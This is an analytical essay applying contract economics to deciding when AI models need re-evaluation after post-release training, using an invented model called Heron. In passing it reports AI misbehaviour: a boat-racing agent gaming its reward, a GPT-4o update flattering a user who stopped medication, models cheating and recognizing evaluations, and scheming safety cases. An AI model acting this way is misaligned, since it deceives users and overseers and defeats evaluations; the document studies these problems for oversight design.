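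Hart's discussion of private prisons is closer to the Heron case because outsiders bear much of the harm. American governments write detailed contracts with prison companies on matters such as food, hygiene and health care. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny argued in 1997 that these contracts leave large gaps around the use of force and the quality of guards, so a company can save money by hiring unqualified guards. They concluded that the case for private maximum-security prisons is weak, but that private provision may make sense where innovation matters and violence is a small problem. By the same reasoning, the more harm an AI developer's model could do, the stronger the case for taking decisions away from the developer.

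### Why the parties don't write a better agreement

The June agreement could address this by mentioning the September training. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, explains why people often fail to include such terms. Anyone can foresee that the price of oil might rise, but the parties to a particular contract may not think of it, because thinking through possibilities takes time and lawyers' fees. Each side also looks mainly for problems that would hurt itself. In June, Heron's company may already be planning the September training, but it has little reason to mention it if the evaluator would respond by asking for a restriction.

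Tirole also shows that contracts can be too complete. Each party may spend more on investigating possibilities than the two gain from it, partly to avoid being exploited later. An agreement meant to list every future update to Heron would cover many that never happen and still miss techniques that nobody has invented yet.

Another difficulty is proving whether a party kept the agreement. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) points out that the parties may be unable to describe future situations well enough for a court to verify which one occurred. Economists call a term unverifiable if an outsider cannot establish whether someone kept it, even when the parties know. "The company must not make Heron more dangerous" is probably unverifiable.

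In the basic model of *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025), one party can prove a breach only with evidence that could not have arisen if the other had kept its promise. AISI's comparison of two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints would not meet this standard, because chance alone could explain the difference between their results.

A promise to notify the evaluator before any further training would be easier to enforce. If a genuine training log shows a run in September and the evaluator received no notice, the company broke its promise, whatever the training did to Heron's abilities. Agreements are therefore easier to enforce when they refer to the developer's actions, such as training, than when they refer to danger. The disadvantage is that agreements based on actions also apply to harmless training.

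Maskin and Tirole raised a theoretical objection to all this in 1999. As Hart recounts, they showed that a clever contract can make people reveal facts that both parties know but cannot prove. One party states the fact, and the other may challenge it. The contract then offers a choice that only a liar would accept, and whoever turns out to be wrong pays a large fine. Hart knows of no real contract that works this way, and he takes this as a sign that people are not fully rational. The scheme would also be hard to use for Heron because the evaluator usually doesn't know the truth. A simpler version might still help, in which the evaluator could challenge the company's claim that an update is minor, and whoever was wrong would pay for the test that settled it.

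### Why vague wording survives

Even billion-dollar contracts contain phrases such as "best efforts" and "reasonable care". Corrao and colleagues explain this by separating the cost of writing a contract from the cost of gathering evidence later. If writing has even a small cost, the best contract is coarse, meaning it sorts a continuous range of actions into a limited number of classes and treats all actions in a class alike. As classes get narrower, the benefit of splitting a class shrinks with the cube of its width, while the cost shrinks only with the square, so eventually another split isn't worthwhile. Even large evidence costs do not have this effect on their own.

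In the contract model, the upper limit on the number of classes does not depend on how much is at stake, which may be why high-value contracts can be as vague as low-value ones. But that model covers actions that vary along a single scale, and updates to an AI model vary in many ways.

An evaluation agreement can reasonably be somewhat imprecise, but it matters who interprets it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provider that promises to re-evaluate its deployed models before "major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The paper scored this promise at 0% for evaluation frequency because it gave no specifics, and recommended using both a fixed period and a change in effective compute. If the provider alone decides which updates are "major", the promise barely constrains it.

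### A worked example

In this invented example, further training after Heron passes its evaluation would cost the company $2 million and earn it $10 million. The training would also add $25 million in expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). The company would bear a tenth of that, $2.5 million, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest.

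- The company gains 10 − 2 − 2.5 = 5.5.
- Society as a whole, including the company, loses 17, since 10 − 2 − 25 = −17.

The company therefore has a reason to go ahead with training that does far more harm than good. A penalty of 20 would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 5.5/20, or 27.5%, because the expected penalty has to exceed the gain of 5.5.

Now suppose the training adds an expected harm of only 3. Society gains 5 from the upgrade, and a ban on further training would forfeit that gain. If a re-evaluation reduces that gain by 1, society can check the upgrade and still gain 4.

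The parties can't know in June which kind of upgrade they will get. The table shows the results for society, and the last column assumes that one upgrade in four is the dangerous kind.

| Rule | Dangerous upgrade (harm of 25) | Mild upgrade (harm of 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −17 | +5 | −0.5 |
| Ban on further training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Re-evaluation before release | −3 | +4 | +2.25 |

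Re-evaluation loses 3 on a dangerous upgrade because the company has paid for the training and the test but cannot release the upgraded model. With these numbers, re-evaluation is better than a ban if fewer than about 57% of upgrades are dangerous, and better than having no rule if more than about 7% are. Below 7%, the tests cost more than they save, which is an argument against re-evaluating after every trivial change.

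The table assumes that the test is always right. If it misses a dangerous upgrade, society loses 18. If one upgrade in four is dangerous, re-evaluation is no better than a ban once the test misses 60% of the dangerous ones.

### Liability, decision rights and triggers

The law could instead make the company pay for all the harm it causes. The company's costs and benefits would then match society's, so it would want to pay for a re-evaluation even if no rule required one. This is a strong argument for liability, but it depends on victims being able to prove that Heron caused the harm and on the company being able to pay. An expected harm of 25 could be a 1% chance of a disaster costing 2,500. If the company could pay only 500 before going bankrupt, its expected bill would be 5. It would still expect to gain 3 from the dangerous upgrade, so it would go ahead.

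Another option is to give someone besides the developer a say in what a change to a model requires. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a regulator that certifies advanced models. A developer would notify the regulator when it planned to fine-tune a certified model to fix a safety or security problem. The model would generally stay in use, and a significant change would lead to a representative sample of evaluations.

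Whoever receives the residual rights may misuse them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers who should decide about unforeseen uses of personal data. Companies that hold the data would exploit it, while the people it describes would tire of constant requests for consent. An intermediary acting for those people might have interests of its own or come under the companies' influence. An AI evaluator could likewise come under a developer's influence if it relies on the developer for fees or access to models.

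A re-evaluation trigger transfers control only when a stated event occurs. The closest economic model is Aghion and Bolton's from 1992. As Hart describes it, control of a firm passes from its manager to an investor when business is bad. Kaplan and Strömberg later found similar terms in real venture capital contracts. For example, an investor may gain control of a start-up's board if the company's earnings fall below a set level.

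In these contracts, control shifts when the event happens, even if the founder has kept every promise. A trigger can work the same way. If Heron's September training passes a stated limit, the company must have the new checkpoint tested before release, without anyone having to prove that the company did anything wrong or that Heron became more dangerous. Venture capital contracts have an advantage because accountants can check a firm's earnings. A trigger also needs a measure of change that outsiders can check.

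A trigger also needs a penalty for ignoring it, and the company's incentive to ignore it depends on what the company knows. Suppose the company has already spent 2 on training and privately knows that the new checkpoint is dangerous. If it pays for the test, it loses another 1 and cannot release. If it skips the test and releases, it earns 10 and bears 2.5 of the harm, which leaves it 8.5 better off than if it had tested. A penalty of 20 would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 42.5%.

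If the company knows only that one upgrade in four is dangerous, it expects to pass the test most of the time. Skipping the test is then better by only about 2.9, and a 15% chance of detection is enough to deter the company from skipping. It therefore makes sense to have the company commit to a test before training starts, when it knows least about the result.

### How discretion leads to hold-up

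An evaluator with unlimited power to refuse could treat the company as the mine treated the power plant. Suppose the company has finished training a mild upgrade. Releasing it would earn the company 9.7, the revenue of 10 minus its share of the harm. The evaluator could withhold approval until the company paid a higher fee or made an unrelated concession. If they split the 9.7 equally, the company would keep 4.85.

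That still covers a training cost of 2. If training cost 6 instead, the upgrade would be worth making, since society would gain 10 − 6 − 3 = 1. But the company would expect to get back less than it spent, so it wouldn't start.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives an example with the same logic. A chef on a yacht can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. He expects to get a third of the 240, or 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper and expects to get half, or 120, so he learns it.

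A slow regulator can do similar damage even if it wants nothing for itself. If each month of delay reduced the upgrade's revenue by 1, an eight-month review would leave the company with 1.7, less than the original training cost of 2.

Stated criteria and deadlines reduce this risk. Before training begins, the agreement can name the tests, the results that count as a pass, the fee and the number of days allowed for a decision. The company can then work out whether the upgrade is worth making, and the evaluator has less room to demand anything else. But fixed criteria are incomplete too, since a new checkpoint could pass every listed test and still be dangerous in a way nobody expected. The evaluator therefore needs some discretion, perhaps the right to extend the deadline once if it gives a written safety reason.

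The agreement must also say what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the company may then release the update, it has a reason to hand over information slowly. If the update stays blocked, the evaluator can still cause harm by delaying. One solution is to start counting the time only when the evaluator has the access it needs, and to let an independent person settle disputes about whether it does.

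Hold-up can also work in the company's favour. An evaluator may spend months building tests around Heron, after which the company can threaten to end the evaluator's access unless it softens a report. A hospital that has reorganized its work around Heron will object if a regulator tries to withdraw the model. The company is in a stronger position after release than before, so the evaluator and the regulator should settle the update terms in June.

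Even good terms may not last. Moore and Hart observe that the parties to a contract can cancel it and write a new one, which severely limits what a revision procedure in the original can achieve. If Heron's company and its evaluator both decide that the September test is a nuisance, they can agree to drop it. Unless a law or an outsider with enforceable rights prevents the change, a private agreement protects the public only while at least one party wants to keep it.

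### When a rule binds only the firm that adapts the model

So far, the same company has made and updated Heron. Often one company makes a model and another adapts it, and a law could require either of them to ensure that the result is safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this choice as a game between a "generalist", which makes a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use. The game has five steps:

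1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist chooses how much safety to build into the model.
4. The specialist adds more safety or walks away, in which case neither firm earns anything.
5. The firms share the revenue.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and revenue rises with it. Each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally and face no rule, each adds 0.25. The final safety level is 0.50, and each firm's profit is 0.1875.

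Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to ensure safety of at least 0.49, just below the 0.50 the firms already reach. The generalist can then add nothing, because the specialist must supply the full 0.49 itself or give up its revenue. With revenue still split equally, the generalist's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and safety drops to 0.49. Without the rule, both firms would have earned less if the generalist had added nothing, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25.

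The formulas imply that safety could fall further, to 0.38, if the required level were 0.38 and the firms split revenue equally, because the generalist would again add nothing. Laufer and colleagues also analyze a case where the firms renegotiate their shares because of the rule. The generalist then takes about 88% of the revenue and its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.370, while safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

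The paper proves that, in this simple version, some weak rule for the specialist alone will lower safety whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. A rule that requires at least the level the firms would have reached anyway cannot lower it. Rules for both firms can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. These rules commit both firms, whereas a promise would have been unreliable because the specialist would have gained by adding less once the generalist had done its part.

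These results come from assumed costs, not data from real firms. The model also assumes that customers pay more for safety and that the regulator can always enforce its rule. Most importantly for re-evaluation, it assumes that the specialist can only add safety. Real fine-tuning can also remove it, as it did in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues.

The result is still relevant to a law that makes only the firm adapting Heron responsible for testing it, because Heron's developer might then do less safety work. It is less relevant to Heron's September update, because the developer made that update itself and had no other firm to leave the work to.

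### Contracts with the AI system

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) also applies the idea of incomplete contracts to the reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during reinforcement learning. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race. The designers had left finishing the race out of the reward, much as people leave things out of a contract.

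Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, for many of the same reasons as in human contracts. Designers can't think of everything, and stating every wish takes too much work. People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Someone who orders 100 pounds of peas does not expect to pay for rotten ones, even if the contract doesn't mention rot. They propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps in a similar way.

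The contract in their paper is between people and an AI system, so it does not cover what the system's developer owes an evaluator or regulator. Their point about custom is still relevant. A court can draw on long experience of selling food to decide a dispute about peas, but agreements to evaluate AI models are new, so it would find little established practice to help it decide whether a promise to evaluate Heron covers the September checkpoint.

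### What economists have not yet modelled

Researchers have begun to apply the same branch of economics to other questions about AI. *Delegation Rights* (2026) studies who controls an AI agent's power to act through a person's account. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) treats company safety policies as public commitments about which evaluation results permit deployment. But in that paper's model, the AI's capability is fixed and unknown to the human, and the developer does not raise it after the evaluation.

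*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models repeated tests. An evaluator announces how it will choose and score its tasks, and a developer then decides what to train its model to do. A developer that knows the tasks trains for those and neglects other useful abilities, but it has to prepare more broadly if the evaluator picks tasks at random from a private set.

But each round of testing reveals some of the tasks. Truong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the resulting loss, which grows in proportion to n/(n + N), where n is the number of tasks revealed and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 100 revealed per round, the limit reaches about 9% of its maximum after one round and 50% after ten. The evaluator can counter this by adding new kinds of task. A trigger that often repeats the same tests could make them less useful in a similar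 way. However, a developer may want a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, while the developer in this game wants a high one.

The developer in this game chooses its AI model before each test and gains nothing by changing it afterwards. No published work appears to directly model capability gains after a passed evaluation. Such a model would need a developer that can secretly train again after the test and knows more than the evaluator about the result. It would also need to include people outside the agreement who bear most of the harm.

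## What should set off a new evaluation?

Suppose Heron's company and its outside evaluator agree in June that a big enough change to the model will require a new evaluation. They still have to decide what counts as big enough. They could track the computation that goes into further training, set a date, run a short test after every update, list the kinds of change that matter, or wait for someone to report a problem.

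| Trigger | What it measures | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computation or effective compute | The computation behind the model, or its improvement expressed as computation | Cheap training with large effects, new tools, weaker filters | Raw computation is cheap to count, but effective compute requires a series of comparison models |
| Elapsed time | Time since the last full evaluation | Any change before the date arrives | A full evaluation on schedule, even if little has changed |
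| Jump on quick tests | Scores on short automated tests | Abilities outside the tests, especially on long tasks | A short test for every update |
| Listed change | Whether the developer has retrained the model, added tools, loosened filters or admitted new users | Changes that nobody thought to list, and outsiders' new techniques | Many tests of harmless changes |
| Incident or new finding | Reports of harm, near misses and newly discovered abilities | Dangers that nobody has noticed | Little in advance, but the harm may come first |

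Heron's September training probably used little computation compared with its first training run, so a trigger based on raw computation would not have required a test. A rule requiring a test every six months would have led to one in December, three months after customers received the new checkpoint. A list of triggers that included changes to training, tools and filters would have required a test before the release of each of the three updates.

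A list of triggers has to cover more than changes to the model's weights. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers sketched the system that Google's staff would use and counted eleven components, including memory, tools, access rules and human reviewers, but DeepMind had tested only the language model.

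A trigger based on new findings is useful when a model turns out to be more dangerous even though its developer hasn't changed it, as with Project Naptime's scaffolding for GPT-4 Turbo. Its weakness is that the finding may be that someone has already been hurt. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, repeats an exchange from before the withdrawal in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

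A developer can combine several triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, used both a fourfold rise in effective compute and a six-month interval as triggers, and let a company officer call for a full assessment at any time.

### Estimating effective compute

The simplest measure of a model's size is the number of operations that computers perform to train it. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this is the best first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. A developer can calculate the number before training begins, and a company that rents out computers can confirm it. A developer that trains less to stay under a limit will usually get a weaker model. But the filter does not help much in deciding when to test a model again, because once Heron's first training run has passed the limit, the total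 stays above it whatever the company does next.

Raw computation also leaves out better methods. If a company learns to get the same result from half the computation, its next model can improve without any increase in computing. Effective compute takes account of both. A company could estimate it in five steps:

1. Choose tests that are relevant to the danger, such as programming and biology questions.
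2. Train several models of different sizes by one fixed method, and plot their scores against computation.
3. Give the new model the same tests.
4. Read off the curve how much computation the fixed method would have needed to reach the new score.
5. Divide that by the computation behind the model that last had a full evaluation.

Davidson and colleagues calculate compute-equivalent gain in a similar way, but it measures the effect of one technique, while effective compute combines the effects of everything that has changed.

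Suppose each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points to a hacking test. Heron used 100 units of computation and scored 50. A successor uses 200 units and better methods, and scores 58. The old methods would have needed 100 × 10^(8/10), or about 631 units, to reach 58, so effective compute has risen about 6.3-fold. The extra computation accounts for a factor of 2 and the better methods for the remaining factor of about 3.2. A fourfold rise in effective compute adds about 6 points, since 10 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 6.

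The measure works poorly for post-training, partly because the curve in step 2 describes initial training runs. Heim and Koessler point out that the established relationships between computation and performance do not cover fine-tuning. Anthropic likewise defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, and said that how to measure it was an open research question.

Post-training also tends to improve some skills much more than others, so the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. Suppose Heron's September training adds 12 points on a hacking test, equivalent to a 16-fold rise in effective compute, and nothing on three other tests. If the company weights all four tests equally, the average rises by 3 points, equivalent to a twofold rise. A fourfold trigger would not fire, even though Heron had become far better at the most dangerous skill. The company can avoid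 this by applying the trigger to each dangerous skill separately.

Researchers have not agreed on which prompts to allow during the tests or when in development to run the tests. A new tool may also let Heron complete a task that every model on the curve failed, and the company would then have to guess how far to extend the curve.

Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for a company's internal use but advise regulators against it for now. Outsiders would need details of the company's methods to check the figure, and a company could design its model to do badly on the chosen tests. Anthropic used a six-month interval to account for fine-tuning and better elicitation because it had no precise way to measure their effect.

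### How much can change in six months?

Choosing a fixed interval between evaluations means assuming how fast models improve. The best-known estimates come from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues there (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

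A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. A seven-month doubling time gives a factor of 1.8 in six months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's rate as a doubling every four months, which gives a six-month factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which gives 2^(183/89), or about 4.2. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's previous set gave 109 days, or a factor of 3.2.

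These rates describe successive models, many of them with new pretraining, so they are only a rough proxy for gains within one model. A time horizon also measures task length, so a fourfold longer horizon does not necessarily mean four times the danger or a fourfold rise in effective compute. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns gains within one model. Their range, converted to six months, is roughly 2-fold to 6-fold, though it rests partly on guesswork.

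The pace may also be rising. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR called the estimate very uncertain and that Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the published report. If the estimate is right, a company that chose a six-month evaluation interval at the old pace would need to cut it to three months to keep the amount of untested improvement the same.

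*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, argues that such trends exaggerate progress on real work. It cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. METR's latest results support part of Naam's case. Although *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are rising fast and becoming harder to measure, METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations that models designed to be useful, according to Newsroom America. Progress has been faster in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. A computer can also often check whether a hacking attempt succeeded, so it is safer to assume the faster rates for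 hacking.

### How small updates add up

A trigger that measures growth also needs a starting point. Suppose Heron's company makes five updates, each of which multiplies effective compute by 1.5. Together they multiply it by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If the company compares each update with the previous one, a fourfold trigger never fires, because every comparison shows growth of only 1.5 times.

If the company instead compares each update with the evaluated version, the totals are 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.1. The fourth update triggers a new evaluation and becomes the starting point once that evaluation is complete. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured change this way, from the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment.

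Even with the right starting point, the company can release three updates that together bring a 3.4-fold improvement without a full evaluation. A time limit helps because it eventually requires one even if the total improvement stays below fourfold.

The fourth update overshoots the limit because it raises the total from 3.4 to 5.1 in one step. If the rule allows the company to test soon after release, customers receive the 5.1-fold version before it has been evaluated. Requiring the evaluation before release prevents this.

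### Leaving a safety margin

Suppose Heron's capability threshold for hacking is 70 points on the test described above. A fourfold trigger lets the score rise by almost 6 points before the next full evaluation, so a model that scores 69 in June could cross the threshold without a new test. To prevent this, the company can set an alarm at 64 and apply the stronger safeguards to any model that reaches it. If chance can make a score 4 points too low, the company has to lower the alarm to 60.

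The margin also has to allow for abilities that the June testers failed to bring out. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by trying harder to elicit those abilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for tests on versions without safety training and for testers to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. If the testers used a technique in June, an outsider who applies it in September is less likely to discover an ability they missed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers either keep a margin for later post-training gains or use the latest post-training techniques during the test.

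The other part of the margin depends on a forecast. Anthropic's staff had to estimate informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests. The policy described this as very difficult. It also let the responsible officer reduce the fourfold allowance for a model just below a threshold, which is sensible because such a model has the least room to improve before crossing it.

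Google DeepMind assumed that if Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below an "alert threshold", models developed before the next regular test would stay below the dangerous level. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve some of the tested abilities, because they are useful in products. For example, a model that understands its own situation may be a better assistant, but it is also better equipped to scheme. DeepMind therefore needs to explain why its own development work will not close the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level before the next test.

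The 10 points between Heron's alarm and its threshold correspond to a tenfold rise in effective compute. With a margin that wide, the company could spend a long time paying for safeguards that the model does not yet need, and users would put up with refusals that protect nobody.

### A quick test before the full evaluation

To save money, a company can run a short automated test after every update and a full evaluation only if the short test shows a jump in capability. The short test can give a false alarm, which leads to an unnecessary full evaluation, or miss a real jump, which lets a more dangerous model through without one.

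Suppose a company makes 100 updates, 10 of which are serious enough to need a full evaluation. A quick test costs 1 unit and a full evaluation costs 20, so fully evaluating every update would cost 2,000. The company instead runs the quick test on all 100 updates, and it flags 9 of the 10 serious ones and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The company then runs 18 full evaluations and spends 100 + 18 × 20 = 460 in total, but it misses one serious update.

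If the company lowers the quick test's alarm threshold, the test might flag all 10 serious updates and 27 harmless ones, bringing the total cost to 840. The extra 380 is worth spending if the missed update would have done more harm than that. A dangerous model can do far more damage than an unnecessary test, so the company should usually accept many false alarms.

A lower alarm level does not help if the dangerous ability never affects the score. Quick tests consist mostly of short tasks, so they can miss the ability to carry out something as long as AISI's simulated network attack, which takes 32 steps. Other tests have become too easy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that many leading models score highly on routine hacking tests. If Heron scored 95 out of 100 on its hacking test, the remaining 5 points would be too few to show even a fourfold rise. Lawrence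 Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to recognize when they are being evaluated.

The company can estimate how often its quick test misses serious changes by running full evaluations on a random sample of the updates that passed it. If the test misses them regularly, the company needs a better one.

### Conditions that void a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon (2014) explain that a change to the system can make a claim in the argument false or unsupported, and that developers traditionally trace the consequences by hand. They propose a method for highlighting which parts of the argument a change affects.

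A developer can make that work easier by stating in advance what would void each claim. Heron's safety case might include these three:

| Claim | Evidence from June | What voids the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Heron cannot carry out a long attack on a company network | Hacking tests without a tool for running code | Further training, a code-running tool, or a better result from an outside tester |
| The filter stops dangerous biology requests | Experts' attempts to get around it | Looser settings, or a jailbreak that works reliably |
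| Attackers cannot fine-tune Heron | No public fine-tuning service, and secure storage of the weights | The launch of such a service, or theft of the weights |

The September and October updates would void the claim about network attacks, and the December update would void the claim about the filter. The company would then repeat only the tests that support the affected claims.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case with numerical limits. It leaves a buffer for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and another for additional training that uses up to 10% of the original pretraining compute. The developer must prepare a new case once the system has exceeded these buffers. The limits are only illustrative, and 10% looks generous. Davidson and colleagues found large gains from fine-tuning that used less than 1% of the original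 training compute, so a developer could fit ten such rounds under the limit.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, by Cârlan and colleagues, proposes attaching measurements called "safety performance indicators" to the claims in a safety case. The developer keeps updating these measurements with new data about the system to check whether each claim still holds. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the proposal as a partly automated way to revise a safety case over time. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a safety case about hacking.

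For Heron, an indicator might be the success rate on a hacking test the company runs weekly, with an acceptable range of 0 to 10%. If the rate reached 15%, the company would have to reconsider the claim about network attacks. This combines a quick test with a listed condition. As with every quick test, the indicator can stay within its range while the model gains an ability that the test does not cover.

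Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this with a formal procedure for making changes, indicators that stay within preset limits, and a comparison showing no statistically significant loss of safety relative to the previous version or another reference system.

That comparison is risky for two reasons. If the developer always compares an update with the previous version, small losses can accumulate, as they did over Heron's five updates. A test with few attempts, like AISI's comparison of two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints, may also fail to confirm a real change. The developer should instead compare the update with the evaluated version and show that any loss of safety is smaller than a stated amount.

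DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had an expiry condition: it covered "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues criticize this limit as informal, because DeepMind did not tie it to anything measurable. They want a safety case to specify the model version, setting and levels of ability it applies to. They would also require the developer to collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses and use them to revise its estimate of the remaining risk.

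### Matching the evaluation to the update

A full safety case for every update would be excessive, since many updates fix bugs or add small conveniences. The article on the OECD's website, which presents research by The Future Society, a nonprofit, and does not represent the OECD's views, proposes to match the amount of oversight to the kind of update:

- Updates that expand a model's abilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment. The article's examples include longer answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and a Gemini app for iPhones.
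- Minor performance improvements and updates to tools for programmers would need a simplified assessment or none.
- Regulators and companies would encourage updates that improve safety.

The proposal draws on 143 changelogs (published lists of changes) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase "systemic risk", roughly large-scale harm to society, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security. Updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their first releases.

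These figures show that updates often change models substantially, but not that 61.1% of updates made a model more dangerous. The researchers classified updates by type, and they counted an iPhone app as a possible increase in risk because it reaches more people, even if the model behind it is unchanged. Such an app doesn't seem to need a comprehensive assessment unless it brings in a new kind of user, such as children.

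The lighter categories could also let dangerous updates through, especially if the developer alone decides which improvements are minor. An update meant to improve safety can have side effects, so it still needs a quick test. Because the categories apply to one update at a time, many minor improvements could add up to a large one without requiring a full assessment. The proposal would work better with a running total of improvements since the evaluated version. It also calls for standard public documentation of every change, which would help outsiders keep that total.

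### Can evaluators keep up?

Developers can object that frequent testing will delay useful updates and cost too much, and that hurried evaluators will do shallow work. In July 2026, some evaluators complained to Axios that they were getting days to study a model before release, instead of the weeks they once had. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits prevented large or thorough evaluations.

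Harder tests are also expensive to build. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a version of a popular hacking test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running it.

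Reviewing the developer's argument also takes time. Barrett and colleagues had six people work about one day a week for three months on a single round of comments, without testing the model. That is around four person-months. If 61.1% of the 143 updates in the OECD-published study had needed a comprehensive assessment, each of the five developers would have faced about one a month, enough to occupy about four full-time reviewers per developer. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it could not wait three months for each review. Six people working full-time could finish a review in about three weeks, if enough qualified people were available.

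Evaluations are shallow partly because of the terms on which evaluators work. Developers give them access voluntarily, and Chan told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the company. He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. An agreement that requires a new evaluation can also guarantee a minimum number of days for testing, enough use of the model to run the tests, and payment that does not depend on the result.

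Evaluators can also start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues that waiting until just before release is too late because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Tests during training would also give evaluators time to prepare for the finished update, which they would still have to test.

Evaluators don't have to build new tests from scratch for every update. Heron's evaluator can reuse most of its June tests in September if it keeps some private and replaces those that have become too easy. If it has only three weeks, it should spend them on the hacking tests and rely on quick checks for everything else, because the September training was in programming.

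## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept to it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote re-evaluation triggers into their safety policies in 2023 and 2024, when no law required them to. Each company set a number for how much a model could improve before the company tested it again. All three have since dropped those numbers. Their later policies rely on dates and on phrases such as "significantly more capable", which each company interprets for itself.

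### The first promises had numbers

| Company and date | Rise in effective compute that calls for a new test | Time limit | Gain this allows on Heron's hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | Three months | About 6 points |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold | None | About 3 points |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning progress | About 8 points |

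The last column uses the invented scale on which a tenfold rise in effective compute adds 10 points to Heron's score.

Some of these promises were firmer than others. Anthropic wrote that it "will" test, while DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming" to. OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The South Korean company NAVER followed in June 2024 with a plan to test its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold.

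Anthropic chose to retest after a fourfold rise in effective compute because it meant its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold rise away from being dangerous. Even a model that only just passed would therefore be tested again with a factor of 1.5 to spare. The three-month limit was meant to cover gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

### How Anthropic's three months became six

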